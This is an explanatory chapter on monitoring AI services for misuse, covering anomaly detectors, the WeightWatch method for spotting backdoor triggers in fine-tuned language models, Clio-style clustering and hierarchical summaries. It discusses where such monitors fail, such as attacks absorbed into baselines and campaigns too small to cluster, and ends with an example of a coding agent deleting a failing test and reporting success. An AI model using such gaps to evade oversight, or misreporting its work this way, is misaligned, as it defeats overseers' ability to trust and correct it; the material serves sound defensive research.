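The classifier in the data-theft example missed the cryptocurrency miner because none of the threats in its training data differed from ordinary accounts in processor load. An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of threats. If most accounts keep a processor 5% to 20% busy and the miner keeps one 98% busy all night, the difference is enough to raise an alarm. The new backup program also raises an alarm, for the same reason.

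### Fitting a model of normal activity

Builders collect ordinary activity, such as a month of log records, without labelling any of it. The model they fit to these records can be as simple as an average and a spread. It scores each new event by how far the event departs from the records. The builders set the threshold from the scores of ordinary events, as they would for a supervised classifier. Recall depends on whether threats happen to be unusual in the measurements the builders chose.

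Most of the differences between detectors lie in how they measure "far".

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a company records how many hours a day each account is logged in and how many files it opens. It rescales both numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People who work longer open more files, so the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9. One account scores (2, 2), with long hours and many files. Another scores (2, −2), with long hours and hardly any files, which is how the cryptocurrency miner might look.

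In ordinary distance, both accounts are √8 ≈ 2.8 from the average. A rule that checks each measurement separately can't tell them apart either, and about one account in twenty is two standard deviations from the mean on any one measurement. The Mahalanobis distance also takes the correlation into account:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the list of measurements and μ is the list of their means. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. With these two measurements, the formula becomes

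d² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

For (2, 2), d² is 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.2, so the distance is about 2.1. For (2, −2), d² is 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, so the distance is about 8.9. The distances differ because the formula divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance in that direction. Normal accounts vary a lot in the direction where hours and files rise together (variance 1.9) and very little in the direction where one rises as the other falls (variance 0.1).

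If the measurements follow a bell curve, a share e^(−d²/2) of normal accounts lies beyond distance d. About 12% of normal accounts would be further out than (2, 2), and practically none would be further out than (2, −2). Flagging accounts beyond a distance of 3.7 would give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Real activity usually has more extreme values than a bell curve, so it is better to set the threshold from observed scores.

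For images and text, builders often compute this distance on a neural network's internal features. If the network was trained to classify its inputs, they use the distance to the nearest class average.

### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability for each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Builders can train one on normal logs or conversations and use its per-token perplexity as the anomaly score:

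perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 100 if every token has a probability of 0.01. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, perplexity depends on the order of the tokens, so it can reveal an agent that runs familiar commands in a strange sequence.

Averaging can hide a short anomaly in a long record. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.5, replacing one of them with a token that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity only from 2 to about 2.3. Builders can score short stretches of text instead and keep the highest score, but this gives each record more chances to raise a false alarm.

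### Boundaries and neighbours

A one-class method draws a boundary around normal activity. One version looks for the smallest sphere, with centre c and radius R, that contains most of the n training records:

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) × sum of ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The ξᵢ measure how far each record lies outside the sphere. The builders choose ν, which limits the share of training records left outside, so ν = 0.01 leaves out at most 1%. The function φ transforms the measurements first, so a sphere in the transformed space can correspond to an irregular boundary around the original data. A new event raises an alarm if ‖φ(x) − c‖² exceeds R².

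These methods use one standard for all activity, which is a problem when some normal activity is much more regular than the rest. A company's scheduled jobs might start one second apart every night, while its employees log in several minutes apart. A gap of ten seconds is odd for a job and unremarkable for an employee. The local outlier factor (LOF) handles this by comparing the density around an event with the density around its neighbours:

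reach(p, o) = the larger of the distance from p to o and the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour

density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the k nearest neighbours o of p)

LOF(p) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(p)

An event has a LOF of about 1 when the density around it is similar to the density around its neighbours. If a stray job has a density of 0.1 and its neighbours, the scheduled jobs, have a density of 1, the stray job's LOF is 10. A simpler related method, usually called KNN, scores an event by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, without comparing local densities.

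Two other common methods are isolation forests and reconstruction error. An isolation forest builds many random trees, each of which cuts the data at random values of random measurements until every record is alone. Unusual records tend to need fewer cuts, so the score depends on the average number of cuts across the trees. The reconstruction method trains a neural network to compress normal records and rebuild them. The network tends to rebuild unfamiliar records badly, so the size of the error is the score.

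### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

All of these scores measure how unusual an event is. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why security teams hardly used machine learning to detect network intrusions, even though anomaly detection offered a way to find attacks that nobody had anticipated. The operators they knew of instead used Snort, a program that matches traffic against written rules. Anomaly detection assumes that attacks look different from normal traffic, an idea they trace to Dorothy Denning's work in 1987. In tasks where machine learning does well, such as spam filtering, the builders have examples of every category, whereas an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and treats everything else as suspect. In their view, this can work if the model of normal activity is very precise or if mistakes have minor consequences.

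False alarms take up a lot of time when an analyst has to investigate each one, and Axelsson's 1999 arithmetic still applies. But an alarm can trigger another automatic check instead. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe passes 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which adds little computation. On the million-conversation service, that would be 55,000 conversations a day, far too many for people to read. The objection about false alarms is therefore weaker in 2026 for monitors that only trigger another automatic check, and about as strong as before for those that alert people or block users.

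Sommer and Paxson also objected that an anomaly score doesn't show what the anomaly means. A Mahalanobis distance of 8.9 could come from a miner or from an employee who left a session open over the weekend. Language models have made anomalies easier to interpret. For *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) collected the conversations with the ten highest and ten lowest scores on each of their measurements, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 summarise each group's common features in at most ten words. Such a summary helps an analyst see why an event scored high, but the analyst still has to decide whether the event is a threat.

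The variety of normal traffic remains a serious difficulty. Sommer and Paxson show an earlier study's graphs of office network traffic at five time scales, from 100 seconds to a hundredth of a second. The traffic is about equally bursty in all five, so averaging over longer periods doesn't produce a steady baseline. AI agents have brought new variety, and Abbasi and colleagues found that unfamiliar tools can multiply false alarms even when the agents' behaviour is the same.

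Evaluation hasn't become much easier either. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) examines public time-series datasets, including some from NASA. In several, a single continuous stretch marked as anomalous makes up more than half of the test data. In about a dozen others, it makes up at least a third. These proportions are far higher than in real use, and the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited in 2026 have the same fault.

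The critique is out of date in one respect, because operators now use machine learning widely. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on its production traffic. But those classifiers are supervised, so they don't answer the objections to anomaly detection.

### Density depends on how the data are recorded

Deciding which events are unusual is also harder than it seems. A natural definition counts an event as unusual if normal events are sparse around it, meaning that their probability density there is low. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show that which events meet this definition depends on how someone chose to record the data.

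Suppose accounts copy x gigabytes an hour, with a density of e^(−x), so that the average is 1 gigabyte and larger amounts become steadily rarer. Another engineer records the logarithm, z = ln x. Both records contain the same information, since either number can be calculated from the other. But the logarithm stretches out small values and squeezes large ones together, and density has to be adjusted for that:

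density of z = density of x / |dz/dx| = x × e^(−x)

| Amount copied in an hour | Density on the gigabyte scale | Density on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 gigabytes | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 3 gigabytes | 0.050 | 0.15 |

The 3-gigabyte hour has about one-twentieth the probability density of the other hour on the gigabyte scale, but about 15 times its density on the logarithmic scale. A detector that flags the lowest densities could therefore raise an alarm for either hour, depending on which scale the logging software uses.

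Le Lan and Dinh prove that some reversible transformation of the data can produce almost any ranking of events. Another transformation makes the density the same everywhere, so no event stands out. This is true even if the model of normal activity is perfect, so more training data can't fix it. The proof covers continuous measurements, but they note that text has a similar problem, because probabilities depend on arbitrary choices such as how to split words into tokens.

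The result means density-based detectors can't be guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that they usually fail, because engineers don't normally choose the worst possible representation. The simplest changes, such as switching from gigabytes to megabytes, also don't affect the Mahalanobis distance, though taking logarithms does.

One remedy is to divide an event's density under normal activity by its density under some background distribution. The adjustment appears in both densities and cancels out. But the builders have to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing where anomalies will be. Le Lan and Dinh prefer the ratio to plain density partly because it makes that guess explicit.

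### Unfamiliar data with high likelihood

Models of normal activity can give unfamiliar data higher likelihoods than familiar data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a neural network that calculates a probability density for any image, on photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new photographs of the same kind and on pictures of house numbers. The new photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

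Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flags images with low likelihood would treat the house numbers as exceptionally normal. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with other image sets and with two other types of model. But a model trained on house numbers didn't give the photographs higher likelihoods. The team could explain the result for a simplified version of Glow from the averages and variances of the two sets of images.

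If accounts have 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve, probability density is highest for an account that is exactly average on all 1,000. Yet real accounts almost all lie about √1,000 ≈ 32 standard deviations from that point. An exactly average account would be extremely rare, but a detector that flags low density would never flag it. Similarly, a log in which an agent repeats one common command a thousand times can have a very low perplexity.

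A typicality test raises an alarm when −log p(x) is too far above or below H, its average over normal data. This catches the exactly average account and perhaps the repetitive agent. But Le Lan and Dinh show that the test still depends on how the data is represented. If a transformation makes the density uniform, every event passes.

### The right features depend on the unknown threat

Scoring the features of a trained neural network avoids modelling every pixel or token, but the network may not have learned the features needed to detect an anomaly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance in its features could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks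 without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

They also tested larger networks trained on a thousand classes of image. A simple classifier couldn't fully separate the hardest sets of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, even though it was trained on examples of both, so no distance measure on the same features could be expected to do better. Where the features did contain useful information, irrelevant ones diluted it. Keeping only the most relevant features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so builders would have to know which kind of unfamiliar image they wanted to detect before choosing features.

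Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on classifiers have no simple fix. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) take a milder view in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They write that such detection works reasonably well in practice, although the theory is very pessimistic. Both views can be true if the unfamiliar data in practical tests happens to differ in features the network has learned.

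### Why every detector needs an assumption about threats

The pessimistic theory rests on the fact that any useful detector leaves most events unflagged, so it has zero recall on a threat made up entirely of such events. Collecting more normal activity doesn't change this, because the builders only learn more about what is normal. Any guarantee of good recall therefore depends on ruling out some possible threats in advance.

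In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied when out-of-distribution detection can be learned. They used PAC learning, a mathematical theory of when a method that sees enough data will probably come close to the best possible result. The paper gives a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and proves that detection is not learnable in several settings. They note that some assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

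Garov and Chaudhuri soften the results further by relaxing the standard for what counts as learnable. The stricter standard requires one amount of data that is enough for every case the theory allows. If the amount may depend on the case, several of the negative results become positive. This is progress in theory, but an operator facing an unknown threat doesn't know which case applies, so they can't tell how much data is enough.

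Operators therefore need to decide how they expect a threat to show itself, in more detail than "an intruder will be unusual", so that the builders know what to measure. For example, they might assume that an intruder will use more processor time than the account's owner, which can be checked against past incidents.

### ADBench: thirty detectors on 57 datasets

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 methods on 57 datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and security, in 98,436 experiments. Fourteen of the methods used no labels, nine were ordinary supervised classifiers, and seven were semi-supervised, meaning they combined a few labelled anomalies with many unlabelled records. Each method was trained with its default settings on 70% of a dataset and scored on the rest.

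None of the 14 methods that used no labels was statistically better than all the others, and some of the neural networks did worse than much simpler methods. With labels for only 1% of the anomalies in the training data, most of the semi-supervised methods beat the best method that used no labels. Most of the supervised classifiers needed labels for 10% to do the same.

| Anomalies labelled in training | Median AUROC, semi-supervised | Median AUROC, supervised |
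|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.73 |

This is good evidence that an operator with a few confirmed incidents should use them. It is weaker evidence about novel threats, because the labelled and test anomalies came from the same datasets and were often of the same kinds, and the experiment didn't include a held-out test.

A second experiment tests that question more directly. Han and colleagues removed the original anomalies from the datasets and inserted artificial ones of a single type. On local anomalies, which differ only from their immediate neighbours, LOF beat the other methods that used no labels. It also beat the methods that used labels, except for one that needed more than half of the anomalies labelled. KNN did best on global anomalies, which lie far from everything, and on dependency anomalies, whose measurements don't vary together as they normally would, like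 the account at (2, −2).

Han and colleagues think that labels helped little here because local anomalies vary too much for a few examples to represent them. The labels may even have misled the methods by drawing them towards the examples. This suggests that a detector tuned on last year's incidents could become worse at finding novel threats. But an operator would have to know the type of anomaly in advance to choose LOF or KNN, and the average results show no safe default.

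Labels did help with clustered anomalies, which resemble one another. LOF did poorly on these, as its formula would suggest. If 50 hijacked accounts all run the same program, each has close neighbours whose own neighbours are just as close, so its LOF can be near 1.

### Attacks in the training data and changing baselines

A month of unlabelled activity may contain an attack. Suppose normal processor load has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, and a miner's load is 10. A detector fitted to clean data places the miner 10 standard deviations from the mean. As mining records enter the training data, they pull the mean towards themselves and, more importantly, increase the standard deviation:

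| Share of training records from mining | Mean | Standard deviation | Miner's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

With a threshold of 3, the detector misses the miner in the last row. Most of the damage in this example can be prevented by using the median instead of the mean and a measure of spread that ignores extreme values. Han and colleagues tested a related problem by repeating each anomaly up to six times in both the training and test data. The AUROC of methods trained without labels fell by a median of 16%, while that of methods trained with full labels hardly changed.

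Operators can't avoid the problem by keeping one clean month of records forever, because normal activity changes. They usually refit the model regularly on recent records, so that the new backup program stops raising alarms once it has run for a while. But the model also adapts to the miner. If the detector compares each account with its own last 30 days, three days of mining make up 10% of the record. By the fourth day, the miner's distance is down to 2.9 and the alarms stop, whether or not anyone has investigated them.

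The operator can instead keep flagged records out of the training data until someone has reviewed them. The detector then keeps flagging the miner, but it also keeps flagging every harmless change until a reviewer approves it. Refitting more slowly gives analysts more time to investigate but also prolongs the false alarms after a new product launch.

### *Watch the Weights*: finding the features in a model's training

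Zhong and Raghunathan applied anomaly detection to language models that someone else has fine-tuned. By July 2025, the website Hugging Face hosted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one model, Llama-2 7B, mostly without full training data. Any of them could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In the models they tested, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. An operator who doesn't know the trigger has no examples to train a classifier on.

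Searching the model's activations for anything unusual works badly when triggers are rare. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the directions in which the activations varied most. These directions separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts when the data included 313 prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only ten. The trigger still affected the activations, but ten prompts were too few to influence which directions the method found.

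Their method, WeightWatch, gets the directions from the model's weights. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and breaks the difference into a sum:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is a singular value decomposition, with the largest σ first. Each u is a direction in a layer's output, and the first ones are those along which fine-tuning changed that output most. WeightWatch takes the first 20 directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer. While the model runs, it measures how closely each token's activations align with each direction and records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. WeightWatch flags a conversation if any value falls outside the recorded range, then expands the range to include that value.

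WeightWatch's ranges were fitted on public collections of ordinary conversations, and the method was tested on nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight of them, it flagged 93% to 100% of the conversations with a trigger. Its false-positive rates on ordinary conversations were 0.2% to 0.7%. On five of the models, it was also compared with two other methods at a false-positive rate of 2%. A detector based on the overall size of the change in activations caught 12% to 97% of the triggers, depending on the model, and a published method called BEAT caught at most 32%.

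These are impressive results for a detector with no examples of the threat. They fit the theory, because the method relies on a strong assumption that fine-tuning introduced the threat. The difference between the original and fine-tuned weights then shows which features to watch, which is the information Li and colleagues found missing in image detectors. But the assumption gives no reason to expect the method to catch a user who misuses an ordinary model in a new way. WeightWatch also needs the original model's weights. With the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

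WeightWatch did less well on broader changes of behaviour. It was tested on three models that had been trained to forget certain topics, such as the Harry Potter books or dangerous biology, with questions about those topics treated as anomalies. It flagged 91% and 95% of the conversations for two of the models, but only 36% for the third.

The exception among the nine backdoor tests involved contaminated training data, and WeightWatch caught only 67% of the triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations. Those conversations had probably already widened the normal ranges. WeightWatch did much better when they repeated the test with other words.

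The false-positive rate falls as WeightWatch processes more traffic. If the mix of conversations doesn't change, the latest of n conversations has a 1/n chance of setting a new highest value in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations. The argument fails when people start using the model differently, because new kinds of conversation are more likely to set new highs or lows.

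Expanding the ranges after each alarm also means that the high detection rates apply to the first use of a trigger. Later conversations that use the same trigger may pass without an alarm unless the operator investigates the first one and restores the old ranges.

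## Clustering: finding patterns across many harmless-looking events

An anomaly detector looks for isolated points, so it can miss threats that resemble one another, such as the 50 hijacked accounts that all ran the same program. Clustering groups similar events, and an analyst then looks for a dense group that nobody expected, such as hundreds of new accounts that all request text about the same obscure product.

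Any one of those requests could come from an honest shopkeeper, and a monitor that checked them one at a time would be right to let them all pass. Only the size of the group and its spread across accounts look suspicious, so clustering is well suited to finding distributed patterns. But someone has to review the groups it produces, and nearly all of them are harmless.

### How k-means forms groups

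The usual method, k-means, treats each event as a point, meaning a list of numbers x. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that make this total as small as possible:

total = sum over all points of ‖x − nearest centre‖²

The k-means algorithm starts with k provisional centres, often chosen at random. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The total squared distance between points and their centres never rises, but the final grouping depends on the starting centres and may not be the best one.

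Every event ends up in a group, even if it resembles nothing else there, and a small campaign may not get a group of its own. Suppose 10,000 ordinary conversations follow a bell curve along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and all the conversations in a spam campaign lie 5 units to one side of the average. With two groups (k = 2), the analyst wants one for the campaign and one for everything else, but the clustering may instead split the ordinary conversations down the middle and put the campaign in the nearer half.

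| Campaign size | Total with the campaign in its own group | Total with the ordinary conversations cut in half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 conversations | 10,000 | about 4,500 |
| 500 conversations | 10,000 | about 11,700 |

The grouping with the lower total is better under the k-means formula, so the larger campaign gets its own group and the smaller one is hidden in a group of ordinary conversations. Increasing k reveals smaller campaigns but gives the analyst more groups to read.

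### Clio, step by step

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic groups conversations with its Claude models. Clio usually starts with a random sample and records attributes of each conversation, called facets. Some facets, such as the number of turns, need no model. For others, such as what the user wanted overall, a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers a set question. The prompt includes instructions to leave out names and other identifying details, and to assume neither good nor bad faith.

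An embedding model then converts each summary of a request into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. Because Clio compares summaries, two users who word the same request differently can end up in the same group. The grouping also depends on which question the summaries answer. All the chemistry conversations group together when the question is about topic, but they may scatter when it is about the user's prompting style.

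Next, k-means sorts the summaries into clusters, which can number in the thousands if the sample is large. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret because attackers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes the groups. For each group, it is given 50 random summaries from inside and the 50 nearest summaries from outside, and it writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries help it choose a name that distinguishes the group from its neighbours.

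Thousands of groups are hard for a person to review, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds each group's name and description, then divides the groups into neighbourhoods of about 40. The model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every group to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats this until the top level has only a few dozen categories.

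One user in the public WildChat collection asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio put the request in a group about technical guidance on developing language models. Two levels up, the category was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That could describe almost any request, so an analyst who read only the top level would learn very little about possible threats.

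Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the groups by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused, and see which groups are growing.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for reading and summarising. For the service with a million conversations a day, that would be just under $500 a day at 2024 prices. They assume about 1,000 tokens per conversation, so the cost would be far higher for long sessions with AI agents.

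### How well Clio recovered known topics

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial transcripts in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It placed 84% correctly in a second set of 19,488 transcripts about 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the artificial transcripts worse.

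These results are limited evidence about novel threats. In the last step, Clio matched its groups to a list of topics that the researchers had given it. The test therefore shows that the groups were mostly consistent with the topics, but not that an analyst would have noticed a topic missing from the list. The topics in the first set also averaged almost 1,000 transcripts each, or 5% of the data, and few campaigns would make up that large a share of real traffic.

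Staff also checked Clio on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their group. The most common error in the summaries was omitting some requests from long conversations that covered several topics. When that happened, the model usually kept the more harmful requests, which is preferable for monitoring.

### The spam network

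Clio's clearest success was finding a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Clio* (2024), dates the discovery to late September 2024. No single conversation broke the company's rules. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the accounts had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to avoid Anthropic's normal filters. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them.

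Anthropic found two other networks this way. In one, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation of this type. It removed these because they were coordinated. The other network was a handful of high-traffic accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude.

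Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a desktop computer, and then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used it. Before that year's US elections, a model picked out conversations about American politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and staff reviewed the groups for harms they had not foreseen.

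Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. Tamkin and colleagues report that the computer-use results helped staff refine the safeguards and act against some accounts, but they don't name any unanticipated harm. The published cases are therefore good evidence that clustering finds distributed patterns, but thin evidence that it finds new kinds of threat. Tamkin and colleagues also don't report how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent, so nobody outside the company can calculate precision.

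### Checking a classifier group by group

Clustering can also reveal where a supervised classifier goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 500,000 conversations for concern, from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (in need of immediate review). For each cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so a straight line through the clusters would account for about half of the variation (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Clusters far from that line are useful because the classifiers may be making mistakes there.

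If the model and the classifier score one conversation differently, the gap may come from random error in either score. Averaging over a group of 400 conversations cuts random error to a twentieth of its size in a single score (√400 = 20), so a large gap between the two averages probably has a systematic cause.

Some groups had high flag rates but low concern scores. These included requests for résumé help, perhaps because résumés contain a lot of personal information, which also appears in attempts to track someone. They also included security-related programming questions and discussions among Dungeons & Dragons players about the combat statistics of their characters and monsters.

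The classifiers also often failed to flag sexually explicit material when the user wanted it translated. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of those role-plays may have been within the rules, so the 31% isn't the classifiers' recall, but the builders can use it to decide where to collect more training examples.

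Clustering helps reviewers find misses in live traffic, where a random sample of unflagged conversations has to be very large to contain even one. If the misses resemble one another, reviewers can find them together. Misses that are too rare or varied to form a cluster are as hard to find as before.

The comparison also depends on the concern score, which Tamkin and colleagues treat as the truth. The score agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but Anthropic's existing tools had already flagged half of those conversations. If Claude and the classifier both score a threat as harmless, its group lies on the line and doesn't stand out.

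### Rare events, intent and unstable groups

Tamkin and colleagues describe several limits of Clio. It isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent, since a bad summary, poor clustering or deliberate evasion could hide it. It also can't establish what users intend, because they may lie about their purpose or divide a task between several companies' models. Anthropic therefore treats a suspicious cluster as a lead, and staff review the accounts before taking action against them.

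Outside researchers have since encountered further problems. In 2026 Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because the researchers couldn't read the conversations. Some questions that worked well on WildChat failed on Claude's traffic.

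Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that group names tend to overstate harm. Ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". One cause is that the naming prompt favours names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which Anthropic describes as a bias towards recall over precision. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so even where nothing went wrong.

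Clustering the same data twice produces different groups. A group that has doubled in size since last month may therefore have grown because the conversations were divided differently, even though users' behavior hasn't changed. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is. An operator can use clustering to discover a pattern and then build a classifier to count it.

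### Privacy thresholds and small campaigns

When used for research, Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that summarizes conversations is told to leave out private details, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, the model that names the groups is also told to leave out private details, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. They found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

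The minimum group size conflicts with threat detection. If a group needs at least 100 accounts, a spam network of 60 won't appear in the results. Anthropic's safety runs therefore omit the minimum sizes and the final check, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Privacy then depends mainly on access, which Anthropic limits to a small number of authorised staff.

*Clio*'s layers come with no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar tool that does have one, called differential privacy. In its simplest form, it limits how much any one conversation can change the probability of any result:

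P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a campaign of m conversations, the limit becomes e^(mε). If ε is 0.1, five conversations can raise the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.6, so a campaign of that size has little effect on what the analyst sees. A hundred conversations could raise it by a factor of up to about 22,000. The guarantee suits research into common uses of AI, but it is designed to hide the information a safety team would need to find a few accounts.

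Researchers disagree about how well the informal layers work. Anthropic reports that privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the 2026 studies and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted. They report that several other AI providers have built similar tools, most of which also lack formal guarantees. Larger minimum group sizes should help protect users, but they will also hide more small campaigns from outside researchers.

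### Summaries of summaries

Another way to find a distributed pattern is to combine everything one account has done. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for computer use. In its example, a user tells Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click doesn't show which.

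A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering the user's intent and any real-world effects. The original interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. Hundreds of summaries then fit into one prompt. For example, 300 summaries of 300 tokens each take up 90,000 tokens. The model reads the summaries and writes a report on the user's overall activity, assigning a level of harm and citing typical interactions so that a human reviewer can check its conclusions.

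The prompt describes known harms but also includes an instruction to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the description didn't explicitly cover. This is only one example, and explosives are a well-known danger, but it is direct evidence that a monitor with open-ended instructions can catch a threat that its builders didn't list.

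Staff judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to assess harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues also call the reports on whole accounts highly reliable but give no figure for them, although these reports matter most for finding patterns spread across many interactions. The method has also had little testing on serious real misuse so far. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

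The two tools should miss different things. A click farm run from one account could show up in that account's report even if no other user did anything similar, but Clio might never form a group for it. A spam network that makes a few innocent-looking requests per account would leave little evidence in any one report, so Clio would be more likely to catch it.

### How investigators noticed real campaigns

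Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) credits Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers with helping staff detect and investigate several operations. The most novel was a commercial service that spread political messages for paying clients. Its operator used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts with invented personalities, and to decide which posts each account should like, share, comment on or ignore. A decision to like one post looks trivial, and the campaign is visible only when someone sees many such decisions together.

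Anthropic credits the tools jointly, so this case doesn't show which one first drew attention to the operation. The spam network is better evidence for clustering because that investigation began with the group itself.

Investigators sometimes have to connect activities that look different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several users who the company suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic linked them by their shared approach and aims. Clio would probably have put their requests in separate groups, because searching apps for passwords and copying a supplier's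 customer data are different tasks.

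## AI monitors: one system reading what another does

An AI monitor works from instructions instead of labelled examples. For example, a general instruction led Anthropic's summariser to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Operators differ in what they show a monitor and what they ask it to do.

### What the monitor reads and returns

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its automated tests. The agent deletes the test and reports that every test now passes. The monitor would receive its own instructions, the programmer's request, and a record of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. Many agents are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they act. An operator with access to the chain of thought can add it to the monitor's input.

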